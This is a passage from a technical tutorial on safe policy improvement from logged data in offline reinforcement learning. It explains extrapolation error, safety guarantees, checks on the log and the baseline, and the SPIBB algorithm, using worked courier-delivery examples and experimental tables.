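# Safe policy improvement from logged data: SPIBB, model-based methods and their combination with offline reinforcement learning

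## The problem: improving a policy from logged data alone

Offline reinforcement learning computes a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, without new trials. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. Safe policy improvement is the narrower task of replacing a rule already in use, which usually produced the record, with one that must be unlikely to do worse.

The task comes up wherever trial and error is too risky. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where hospitals hold long histories of treatments and outcomes but nobody would let a half-trained program experiment with treatments on patients. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, have gas turbine control in mind. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe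 Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, add crop management, where a bad choice may take years to show, and software that runs on many devices and cannot be patched quickly.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a courier company must decide what to do with a parcel when nobody answers the door. The *state* is everything relevant to that decision: the kind of address, the time of day and the number of failed attempts. The *actions* are the courier's options, such as calling again in the evening or leaving the parcel with a neighbour. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *baseline policy*, π_b, is the company's current practice, which can be probabilistic because couriers use some discretion.

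Each action brings a *reward* and leads to a new state. Here the reward is 1 when the parcel reaches its recipient and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 per decision, a delivery two decisions from now counts for 0.81. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards. The score of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its expected return from the starting state.

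A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. If parcel deliveries to one firm always fail and the state leaves out the firm's name, the assumption does not hold.

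Two *value functions* do most of the computational work. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the courier first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The two fit together in the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the expected reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the sums run over next states and next actions. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

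*Policy iteration* alternates between evaluation, which solves this equation for the current policy, and improvement, which switches to the action with the highest Q in every state. Levine and colleagues note that in a problem small enough to store Q in a table, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last, and the process ends at the optimal policy.

That result requires the true P and R, which the company doesn't have. It has a log that records the state, action, reward and next state for each decision. The obvious substitute is the *estimated model*, in which each transition probability is a frequency in the log and each reward is an average of logged rewards. Running policy iteration on the estimated model gives plain offline reinforcement learning, which Laroche and colleagues call "Basic RL" and use as a baseline.

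### How a lucky record becomes a bad policy

Suppose an evening call at an office building succeeds 30% of the time. After a failure the parcel goes back to the sender, so the true value of the action is 0.3. Holding the parcel until morning is worth 0.6, and hundreds of records support that number. Couriers have tried the evening call only twice. Both attempts succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the estimated model then assigns the evening call a success probability of 1.

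The 9% risk applies to each action, and a real log has many actions with few records. Among 20 independent cases of this kind, the probability that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 0.85. The improvement step then selects the action with the highest estimate in each state, so it tends to favor actions whose success rates were overestimated by chance. Twenty attempts per action instead of two would nearly eliminate the problem, because the chance that an action with a 30% success rate shows a rate of 60% or more falls to about 0.005.

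The error also affects earlier decisions. At midday, the courier can leave the same parcel with the firm next door, worth 0.7, or keep it in the van until evening. The best evening action is truly worth 0.6, so keeping the parcel is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and leaving it next door is better. But the false estimate of 1.0 in the evening state makes keeping the parcel appear to be worth 0.9. The new policy therefore keeps it and gets only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. This could happen even with thousands of perfectly accurate midday records, because the error comes from two log records of a later decision.

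*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this *extrapolation error*, meaning error in the estimated value of actions or states that the data cover thinly or not at all. The paper traces it to three sources. The log may contain no relevant records, so the estimated value is whatever the approximation produces there. It may contain too few records to give the right transition probabilities, as with the evening call. And a neural network fitted to the log is most accurate on what is common in the log, which may be rare under the new policy. The paper also derives a recursion for the tabular case, where the error at a state-action pair equals the mismatch in transition probabilities, weighted by the values at stake, plus the discounted error at the states that follow, as in the midday example.

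Online learning has the same errors but mostly corrects them. If the program overrates the evening call, couriers make more evening calls, the calls fail, and the estimate comes down. With a fixed log, there are no new calls whose outcomes could correct the estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard deep learning algorithm. In one set-up, two copies of the algorithm trained on the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions that generated it. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. The algorithm also did poorly when trained on a diverse log of a million steps or on a million steps from a trained expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar outcome on several Atari games, where the existing algorithms did worse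 than the policy that had produced the data. These results apply to the algorithms of the time, and later algorithms were designed in response to them.

There is also a general bound behind the courier example. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider anyone who picks the option x with the highest estimated score f̂(x) when the true score is f(x). They prove that the loss, compared with the best option, is at most

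min over x of { [f(best) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The options here are whole policies and the scores are returns. The first term is small if at least one good policy's return is not badly underestimated, but the second is small only if no policy's return is badly overestimated. A single large overestimate can therefore do serious harm, while underestimates do little. A log full of near-optimal decisions does not help much with the second term, because it leaves the return of every other policy uncertain. Buckman and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that real tasks will usually be close to this worst case because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones.

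A new policy also drifts into unfamiliar states, even without any overestimate. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an older result on imitation learning. Suppose a program learns from correct action labels, errs at rate ε on states like those in its training data, and then acts for H steps. Without further data collection, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If it can gather labels for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows as Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

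### What "safe" promises

The estimated model is one of many models of the environment that are compatible with the data. The *plausible set* contains all models whose transition probabilities and rewards lie within some margin of the estimates. For transitions, the usual measure of distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states, which is at most 2. In the evening-call example, the estimated probabilities of success and failure are 1 and 0, the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

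The margin has to be wide enough that the true environment lies inside the set with high probability, and it should shrink as records accumulate. Laroche and colleagues use

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

where N(s, a) is the *state-action count*, the number of times the log contains action a in state s, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the probability of failure that one is willing to accept.

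The factors inside the logarithm come from the *union bound*, a rule used in nearly every proof in this field. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The bound works well when each failure is rare. For the 20 actions with 20 attempts each, the sum is 20 × 0.005 = 0.10, very close to the exact answer. For the 20 actions with two attempts each, the sum is 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

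A plausible set requires one bound per state-action pair, and all the bounds must hold at once. With 25 states and 4 actions there are 100 pairs, so a total failure probability of 0.05 leaves 0.0005 for each. The term 2^|S| enters because bounding the distance between two distributions involves checking every subset of next states. These terms sit inside a logarithm, which reduces their effect, but the logarithm is still about 25.6 in this example. With two records of a pair, the margin is about 5, which exceeds the maximum possible distance of 2 and so rules out nothing. It takes 13 records to exclude any distribution, and about 5,000 to bring the margin down to 0.1.

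With these pieces in place, a new policy π is a *safe policy improvement* over π_b if

Probability[ ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

where both returns are true expected returns in the real environment. The *allowed loss* ζ is how far below the baseline the new policy may fall. The *failure probability* δ is how often the guarantee itself may fail. If the baseline's return is 0.60 and both numbers are 0.05, then a company that repeated the whole procedure with a fresh log each time would end up below 0.55 at most once in twenty times. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use a stricter definition with no allowed loss: a safe policy does at least as well as the baseline.

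The plausible set gives a computable way to meet the definition. If the set contains the true environment with probability 1 − δ, and a policy performs at most ζ worse than the baseline in every model in the set, the guarantee holds. Robust optimisation searches for such a policy directly. Another approach is to search only among policies for which the guarantee is easy to prove.

The best policy in the estimated model has no such guarantee. Petrik and colleagues bound its distance from the true optimum by 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest margin in the model, where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.95 the multiplier is 760 R_max, while returns span at most 40 R_max, so a single state-action pair with a margin above roughly 0.05 makes the bound uninformative.

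In safe policy improvement, "safe" means only "not much worse than the baseline". Scholl and colleagues call the term overloaded, since in reinforcement learning it can also refer to bad luck in a random environment or to exploration in a dangerous one. If couriers now leave parcels out in the rain, a policy that leaves just as many there counts as safe, and so does one that leaves more if the reward does not account for wet parcels. The guarantee also concerns an average over deliveries, so any single delivery can still go badly.

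### Two uses of uncertainty

Scholl and colleagues classify the methods by how they treat state-action pairs about which little is known. A *value penalty* lowers the estimated value of such a pair during the evaluation step of policy iteration. A *policy constraint* leaves the estimate unchanged and limits which policies the algorithm may choose during the improvement step. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides much of the wider field similarly, into algorithms that keep the new policy close to the old one and algorithms that learn deliberately low values.

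Both can correct the mistake in the courier example. A common penalty is κ/√N(s, a), and whether it is strong enough depends on κ, which the user sets. With κ = 1, the value of the evening call drops from 1.0 to 0.29. The value of holding the parcel until morning, which has 400 records, drops only from 0.6 to 0.55, so holding the parcel now has the higher value. With κ = 0.1, the evening call keeps a value of 0.93 and is still wrongly chosen.

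A constraint could instead fix the evening call at its baseline frequency, say 5%, and let the algorithm choose freely among the other actions. The evening state then gets an estimated value of 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62. This is close to the true value of 0.585 because the false estimate of 1.0 has a weight of only 5%. At midday, keeping the parcel in the van appears to be worth 0.56, so the algorithm still chooses the neighbour, at 0.7.

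The new policy can be kept close to the baseline policy or kept to actions with plentiful data. Suppose that couriers leave a parcel next door in 2% of 100,000 midday cases. Those 2,000 records are enough to estimate the action's effects well. A limit on distance from the baseline would still prevent the policy from raising that share from 2% to 100%, while a limit based on counts would allow it. In a state with only three records, a distance limit of ten percentage points would let the policy move towards an action that was tried once, but a count limit would not.

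Buckman and colleagues call the first kind "proximal" and the second "uncertainty-aware". They point out that a proximal method may miss the optimal policy even with infinite data, because it keeps pulling the policy towards the logged behaviour. Either kind can use a penalty or a constraint. SPIBB, the algorithm of Laroche and colleagues, uses a constraint based on counts. It copies the baseline's probabilities for rarely seen state-action pairs and optimises the rest. Buckman and colleagues cite SPIBB in discussing both families, which suggests that the distinction is not very sharp.

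### Measuring safety in experiments

A proof covers the worst case. To see what typically happens, researchers use simulated environments in which they can compute the true return of any policy, and they report it on a common scale. *Normalised performance* is

(ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)) / (ρ(optimal) − ρ(π_b))

so that 0 means as good as the baseline, 1 means optimal, and negative numbers mean a loss. In a small gridworld of 25 cells that Laroche and colleagues use, the baseline has a return of 0.4 and the optimum is 0.6. A policy with a return of 0.5 scores 0.5, and one that never reaches the goal scores −2.

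The same change in performance produces a larger change in score when the baseline is already good, because the denominator is small. In another of their experiments, the baseline covers 90% of the distance from random to optimal behaviour. A score of −0.5 there means that the policy covers 85% of that distance, only slightly less than the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues repeat the experiment 100,000 times, each time with a fresh dataset. Because averages hide the failures that matter here, they also report the *1%-CVaR* (conditional value at risk), which is the mean performance over the worst 1% of training runs (here, 1,000). It measures the effect of unlucky datasets, not of unlucky episodes under a given policy.

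The two measures can give very different results. In the gridworld, Basic RL beats the baseline on average, but its 1%-CVaR is poor, sometimes even with very large datasets. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline taking some actions so rarely that even a large log contains them only once or twice. When they collected the data with uniformly random actions instead, Basic RL became safe at 100 trajectories, so the size of a log is a poor guide to what can be learned from it.

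The work therefore begins by checking the log and the baseline, and then restricts or penalises departures from the baseline. It next turns to modelling the environment, larger problems and explicit safety limits, and ends with a test before deployment.

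## Checking the logged data and the baseline policy

A training program will turn almost any log into a policy, without warning if the log breaks the assumptions behind the safety guarantee. Many checks of these assumptions require only counting, so there is little reason to skip them.

### Counts and rare actions

The basic check is a table of record counts for every state-action pair, including pairs with no records. The average count isn't enough, because a log of 10,000 decisions over 100 pairs averages 100 records per pair, yet a quarter of the pairs could be empty. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, at least one pair had a margin of error too wide to rule anything out.

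Two numbers summarise the table: the share of pairs whose counts fall below the *count threshold* N∧, and the share of the baseline's decisions that fall on those pairs. Below N∧, SPIBB treats the data as too sparse to rely on and copies the baseline, so if those pairs make up 60% of all decisions, there is little room for improvement.

A state-action pair can have few records because couriers rarely reach the state or because they rarely choose the action there. The ratio N(s, a)/N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, distinguishes the two cases. An action that couriers choose in 0.1% of 5,000 visits has about five records, and at that rate it takes 100,000 visits to collect 100. If the baseline never takes an action, more logging under the baseline won't add any records of it.

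### One policy or several

If the company has written its policy down, it can compare the written probabilities with the logged frequencies in each state. Suppose the policy prescribes an evening call 5% of the time in some state. Over 400 visits to that state, it would produce 20 evening calls on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a log with 60 almost certainly came from a different policy.

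The same comparison across couriers, depots and months shows whether several policies produced the log. It has to examine the couriers' choices separately from the outcomes, because a rise in evening calls in June means the policy has changed, while a rise in the failure rate of evening calls in the same state means the environment has changed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a change of policy does not affect the optimal Q function, but a change in transitions or rewards can.

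A mixed log is therefore still usable, but the baseline estimated from its pooled frequencies describes an average courier. If half the couriers achieve a return of 0.7 and half 0.5, a policy that is safe relative to the average of about 0.6 may still lower the return of the better half.

Counting records cannot reveal information that couriers used but nobody recorded. Suppose couriers make evening calls only when they see a light on, which happens one evening in three. A call succeeds 80% of the time with a light on and 5% of the time without. The log shows an 80% success rate for evening calls, but a policy that always calls in the evening would succeed only 30% of the time. Count thresholds do not catch this when the log contains thousands of such calls. If the lights vary independently from one evening to the next, the log may look normal, and the only check is to ask the couriers how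 they decide.

### Estimating a baseline that nobody recorded

When people make the decisions, the probabilities of their actions are usually unknown. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the same log:

π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s) if N(s) > 0, and 1/|A| otherwise

SPIBB then runs with π̂_b in place of π_b. This estimate is least reliable in states with few visits. If couriers choose the evening call 5% of the time in a state, but the log has only three visits to it and one evening call, the estimate is 33%, and SPIBB copies it because the count is low.

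Suppose an algorithm is safe with allowed loss ζ and failure probability δ when it has the true baseline. With the estimated one, the guarantee against the true baseline becomes

δ̂ = δ + 2δ′

ζ̂ = ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where N is the number of trajectories in the log and δ′ is an extra failure probability that the user chooses. The proof splits the possible loss in two. The new policy may fall short of the estimated baseline, which the original guarantee covers, and the estimated baseline may fall short of the true one. To bound the second part, the proof compares how often each policy visits each state-action pair, with the log's own frequencies as the link between them. Two steps rest on verbal argument more than calculation: that the original guarantee still applies to a baseline computed from the same data, and that the dependence between the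 estimate and the log can only help.

The extra term depends on the number of trajectories rather than the number of decisions, because decisions within a trajectory are not independent. A log of 10,000 decisions from 20 trajectories is therefore small for this purpose. Changing the algorithm's settings cannot shrink the term. If it could, a company could claim that an optimal policy had produced an empty log and receive a guarantee of near-optimal performance.

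In practice the bound is very loose. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1, δ′ = 0.01 and 1,000 trajectories, the extra loss in the bound is about 16, in a gridworld where no return exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 100 million trajectories. The theorem shows that the error goes to zero as the dataset grows, but only experiments can show how large it is with realistic amounts of data.

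Simão and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. The first used random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, a baseline close to optimal, and 250,000 repetitions. With few trajectories, the worst 1% of estimated baselines were clearly worse than the true one, which also weakened SPIBB's results. From around 100 trajectories, SPIBB with the estimated baseline had a 1% quantile (the score that 99% of runs exceed) close to that of SPIBB with the true baseline, and its mean was slightly higher. The suggested reason is that estimation errors favouring good actions improve the policy, while the algorithm can often avoid states where the errors favour bad ones.

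The second set used a simulated helicopter, whose continuous positions and speeds make exact counts impossible. One estimate of the baseline used *pseudo-counts*, which count nearby states as partial matches, and the other was a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. The table also covers Soft-SPIBB, which limits the total deviation from the baseline instead of keeping the baseline's probabilities for rare actions, and RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP), which subtracts κ/√N(s, a) from the rewards. Double-DQN is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety mechanism. Each cell gives the share of 1,000 runs that beat the true baseline's average, then the mean return, then the 1% quantile.

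| Algorithm | Baseline supplied | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline itself | – | 50% / 2.27 / 2.18 | 50% / 2.27 / 2.18 |
| SPIBB | true | 93% / 2.85 / 1.90 | 99% / 3.34 / 2.39 |
| SPIBB | neural estimate | 58% / 2.29 / 1.43 | 97% / 2.97 / 2.15 |
| SPIBB | pseudo-count estimate | 51% / 2.23 / 1.21 | 93% / 2.75 / 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | true | 99% / 2.99 / 2.31 | 100% / 3.54 / 2.82 |
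| Soft-SPIBB | neural estimate | 76% / 2.48 / 1.71 | 99.6% / 3.30 / 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB | pseudo-count estimate | 79% / 2.66 / 1.51 | 98% / 3.45 / 2.09 |
| RaMDP | none | 0.6% / 0.37 / −0.99 | 88% / 3.16 / 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | none | 0.1% / −0.77 / −1.00 | 8% / 0.25 / −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, using an estimated baseline instead of the true one lowers SPIBB's performance only slightly, even though the neural estimate on its own scores only 1.88. With 3,000, SPIBB with an estimated baseline beats the true baseline only slightly more than half the time. That is far better than the methods that use no baseline, but too unreliable to call safe. The settings for the estimated baselines also came from a parameter search in the simulator, which a company with only logged data cannot run.

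### Data from a different policy

Sometimes the company instead knows its baseline exactly, but something else produced the log, such as a trial period with randomised decisions. The proof for SPIBB does not cover this case. It treats a trusted action and the baseline-copied steps that follow it as one long step, and uses the log to determine where that step ends. This works correctly only if the baseline chose the actions in those copied steps when the log was recorded.

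Laroche and colleagues tested this case in their gridworld by collecting data with uniformly random actions while SPIBB kept copying the original baseline. SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB, a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, still clearly beat the other algorithms on 1%-CVaR, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the log had at most 20 trajectories. RaMDP no longer improved on Basic RL, and robust optimisation performed too badly to appear on the graph. HCPI, which adopts a policy only if a statistical lower bound on its return is high enough, had more trouble improving on the baseline than before.

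The ranking of the two SPIBB versions also reversed. With the baseline's own data, the variant that cuts rare actions had done better, because a sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so cutting the rare ones usually helps. In random data, an action's rarity doesn't indicate whether it is bad, and plain SPIBB did slightly better. These results come from one small gridworld, which random actions cover unusually well. Results could be much worse with a log from a different policy that is as selective as the baseline.

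### When the state leaves something out

If the recorded state is sufficient, adding earlier history should not improve predictions of what happens next. A crude check is to split the records of one state-action pair by what happened earlier and compare the outcomes. Suppose evening calls at private houses after one failed attempt succeed in 34% of 200 cases where the first attempt was at midday, and in 18% of 200 cases where it was in the morning. The 16-point gap is almost four times its standard error, so the state should include the time of the first attempt.

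With many variables, splitting by hand becomes hopeless. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, give a general test. It trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the previous state and action from the current ones. On trajectories held out from training, it then averages the product of the two errors:

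{ exp(iμ·S_{t+q+1}) − φ(μ | X_{t+q}) } × { exp(iν·X_{t−1}) − ψ(ν | X_t) }

Here X is a state together with its action, q is a time gap, and φ and ψ are the two models' predictions of the exponentials. Using exponentials with many random choices of μ and ν lets the test compare whole distributions, not just averages. If the state is sufficient, the forward errors are unrelated to the earlier past, and the average is close to zero even if only one of the two models is accurate. The test takes the largest average over all choices of μ, ν and q, and rejects sufficiency if it exceeds a simulated critical value.

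If the test rejects the Markov property, the remedy is to add the previous observation and action to the state and test again until it no longer rejects. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) applies this stopping rule to driving trajectories at significance levels of 0.01 and 0.05. The 0.01 level is the less cautious choice here because it makes rejection harder and so tends to stop at a shorter history. A short log may also pass because the test has too little data to detect a violation. The drawback of adding history is that each step multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer samples for each.

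If the test keeps rejecting no matter how much history the state includes, Shi and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state is hidden and the log contains only observations that depend on it. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) adapts SPIBB to this case. A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a small memory. It has a fixed set of nodes, a rule that gives action probabilities for each node and observation, and a rule that picks the next node. A node might stand for the last two observations. The method treats each pair of node and observation as a state, counts the actions taken in each, and runs SPIBB as usual.

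The guarantee carries over if every long history is equivalent, for predicting rewards and transitions, to some history of at most k observations. Its constant is better than that of plain SPIBB on the enlarged state space because the memory rule is known and only the next observation is uncertain. This reduces the term 2^|S| inside the logarithm to 2^|Z|, where |Z| is the number of observations. With 10 observations and a memory of two, there are 121 nodes and 1,210 node-observation pairs. For 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm falls from about 851 to 19, so the same margin needs about 1/45 as many records per pair.

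The experiments covered three small problems, with 500 logs for each setting. In a maze that nearly meets the assumption, SPIBB was reliable with a threshold of only 5, apart from a dip in the 1%-CVaR. The Voicemail problem violates the assumption for every k. In it, a program must save or delete a message without knowing which the user wants, and it can ask for a noisy hint for a small penalty. With a baseline that used only the latest observation, SPIBB performed worse than the baseline, even when the threshold was raised from 5 to 50. Adding one more observation of memory, with the threshold at 50, fixed this problem.

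This is because random choices can partly make up for missing memory. Once the counts are high enough, SPIBB may drop the baseline's randomness, and it settled on a deterministic policy that did worse. A count threshold protects against noisy estimates, but more data cannot fix a state representation that omits relevant information.

### When the environment drifts

When the data drift, the same action in the same state starts to have different results. Li and colleagues look for the most recent change by testing whether the optimal Q function stays constant, comparing estimates from before and after each candidate date. A company can then train only on the data since that change, though this lowers the counts. Li and colleagues applied the method to a study that sent activity prompts to medical interns' phones, and report an average gain of 100 steps a day per person in some specialties.

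The drift test assumes that the state is sufficient, so it may reject because the state is missing information. The test of Shi and colleagues assumes a stationary process and a single fixed policy, so it may reject because of drift. Plotting the outcomes of a few common state-action pairs by month is a quick way to tell these two causes apart.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIN, an algorithm for gradual drift. SPIN assumes that each policy's *return* follows a smooth trend. Limiting how fast the transitions may change does not give a useful guarantee, because with γ = 0.95, a shift of 0.01 per episode in the transition probabilities can change a policy's return by 3.8 R_max per episode.

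The method first estimates the return a candidate policy would have had in each past episode, by reweighting the logged rewards according to how likely the candidate was to take the same actions. It fits a curve through these estimates and extends it into the future. To get a margin of error, it repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve. It uses half of the log to find a candidate with a high lower bound on future return, and the other half to test that candidate. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the lower bound on its future return exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's. The error rate is exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

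In a simulated recommender system with a target failure rate of 5%, SPIN chose a worse policy in 4.7%, 6.4% and 6.6% of cases as the drift grew faster. A similar method that ignored drift did so in 19.8%, 15.3% and 11.9% of cases. It did worst under the slowest drift because faster drift made its estimates so noisy that it mostly kept the baseline. Slow drift is therefore a poor reason to skip this check. When nothing drifted, SPIN's average improvement was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the method that ignored drift.

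SPIN does not cover sudden jumps, where it is better to use only the data logged after the last change. It also does not cover drift that the policy itself causes, such as interns growing tired of prompts. In that case, the state should include the number of recent prompts. SPIN also requires the logged action probabilities. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating them may raise the failure rate, so a company whose log has both drift and an unrecorded baseline cannot rely on either guarantee if it simply combines the two remedies.

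## Keeping the baseline where data are scarce: the SPIBB algorithm

A company can start changing the policy once it trusts its log and knows its baseline. Microsoft Research's 2019 blog post *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* gives SPIBB's rule as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it".

Laroche and colleagues arrived at this rule by simplifying a harder problem. They wanted to find the policy with the highest return in the estimated model, among all policies that lose at most ζ against the baseline in every plausible model. If every state-action pair has enough records, the best policy in the estimated model meets this requirement. Real logs rarely have enough records, and checking all policies against all plausible models is impractical. SPIBB therefore searches a smaller set of policies, whose gain over the baseline can be estimated reliably from the log. It can miss better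 policies outside that set that also meet the requirement.

### The steps of Πb-SPIBB

Πb-SPIBB is the version with a safety proof. Πb stands for the set of policies that agree with the baseline on every rarely seen pair. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often the log contains each state-action pair, and build the estimated model from the same records.
2. Put every pair with fewer than N∧ records into the *bootstrapped set*. (The name has nothing to do with statistical resampling.)
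3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, compute its Q values in the estimated model.
4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every bootstrapped action. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Step 4 needs only one pass through the actions, so the algorithm takes about as long as ordinary policy iteration. Implementations differ slightly in how they treat pairs whose count equals the threshold. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) bootstraps these pairs too, which matters when the threshold is as low as 3.

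The resulting policy works as if the courier made his usual choice and announced it before acting. If the log has few records of that choice in that state, he goes ahead. Otherwise, the company replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated value among those that have enough records in that state.

Πb-SPIBB can therefore improve on the baseline in a state only if at least two actions there are well sampled. With just one, the company would replace the courier's choice of that action with the same action. A baseline that always takes the same action in a given state leaves no room for improvement, because the other actions never appear in the data and keep their baseline probability of zero.

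### A state with four actions

The table shows one improvement step in a single state, with a threshold of 10. The baseline probabilities come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, while the counts and values are invented. The last column gives the estimated value of the state under each policy.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the log | 2 | 60 | 45 | 4 | – |
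| Estimated action value | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | – |
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Πb-SPIBB | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Plain offline RL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

(The counts are more lopsided than a real log would be. In 111 visits, this baseline would take action 1 about 11 times and action 4 about 22 times.)

Actions 1 and 4 have fewer than 10 records, so Πb-SPIBB keeps their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining probability of 0.7 all goes to action 3, because its estimated value of 0.6 is higher than action 2's 0.5. Plain offline RL always chooses action 1, whose estimated value of 0.9 comes from two records.

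Suppose the true value of action 1 is only 0.3 and the other estimates are right. The state is then worth 0.43 under the baseline, 0.47 under Πb-SPIBB and 0.3 under plain offline RL. Πb-SPIBB still improves on the baseline by 0.04, which equals the estimated gain. Πb-SPIBB and the baseline take action 1 equally often, so an error in its estimated value shifts the estimates for both policies by the same amount. The gain comes entirely from moving a probability of 0.4 from action 2 to action 3, both of which have plenty of records.

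The errors cancel only within the state. The state's estimated value is 0.53 but its true value is 0.47, so an earlier action that leads to it looks slightly too good. This distortion is much smaller than under plain offline RL, which values the state at 0.9 but would actually get 0.3, though the performance bound in the next section still has to allow for it.

### Cutting rare actions: Π≤b-SPIBB

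In the example, Πb-SPIBB still takes action 4 a fifth of the time, although the action's estimated value is only 0.1. Π≤b-SPIBB may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but not raise it, and here it lowers the probability of action 4 to zero.

The improvement step sorts the actions by estimated value and works down the list. Each bootstrapped action gets its baseline probability until the step reaches a well-sampled action, which gets all the remaining probability and ends the step. In the example, action 1 comes first and gets 0.1, then action 3 gets the remaining 0.9, which leaves nothing for actions 2 and 4. If every action in a state is rare, the caps add up to 1 and the policy has to match the baseline.

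Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, and the example shows how it can do worse than the baseline. The gain over the baseline is now 0.04 from replacing action 2, plus 0.2 × (0.6 − q) from replacing action 4, where q is the true value of action 4, estimated from four records. The new policy breaks even with the baseline if q is 0.8 and is worse by 0.02 if q is 0.9. The risk comes from underestimating rare actions, which the baseline may have been right to take. Overestimating a rare action does no such harm, since the new policy cannot take it more often than the baseline does.

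Even so, Π≤b-SPIBB usually does better in experiments than Πb-SPIBB, the version with the proof. Laroche and colleagues expect an exception when a company collects a new log with each new policy. Πb-SPIBB would keep taking action 4 in 20% of visits, so another 100 visits would produce about 20 records and lift the action over the threshold. Π≤b-SPIBB would collect no records of the action, so its low estimate of the action's value would remain uncorrected.

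### Convergence

Laroche and colleagues prove that Πb-SPIBB converges to a policy with the highest return in the estimated model among all policies in Πb. The baseline belongs to Πb, so the final policy does at least as well as the baseline in that model.

The proof removes the constraint by redefining a step. In the new problem, a step starts with a well-sampled action, continues through any rare actions the baseline takes afterwards, and ends when the baseline next picks a well-sampled action. If the courier arrives at the four-action state, the current step ends there with probability 0.7 and continues with probability 0.3, when the baseline picks action 1 or 4. The algorithm can choose any available action at the start of each step, so no constraint remains. The result is a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which steps vary in length, and policy iteration is known to converge in such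 processes.

The same guarantee holds for Π≤b-SPIBB. Because each set of policies contains the previous one, the estimated return never falls from the baseline to Πb-SPIBB, then to Π≤b-SPIBB, then to plain offline RL, but the true returns may come in any order.

### Learning from transitions without a model

The steps above use an explicit table of transition probabilities. *Model-free* methods such as Q-learning skip that table and update Q directly from the log. For each logged transition with reward r and next state s′, they compute a target and move Q(s, a) towards it. Laroche and colleagues give this target for Πb-SPIBB:

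y = r + γ · Σ_rare π_b(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′) + γ · [ Σ_common π_b(a′ | s′) ] · max_common Q(s′, a′)

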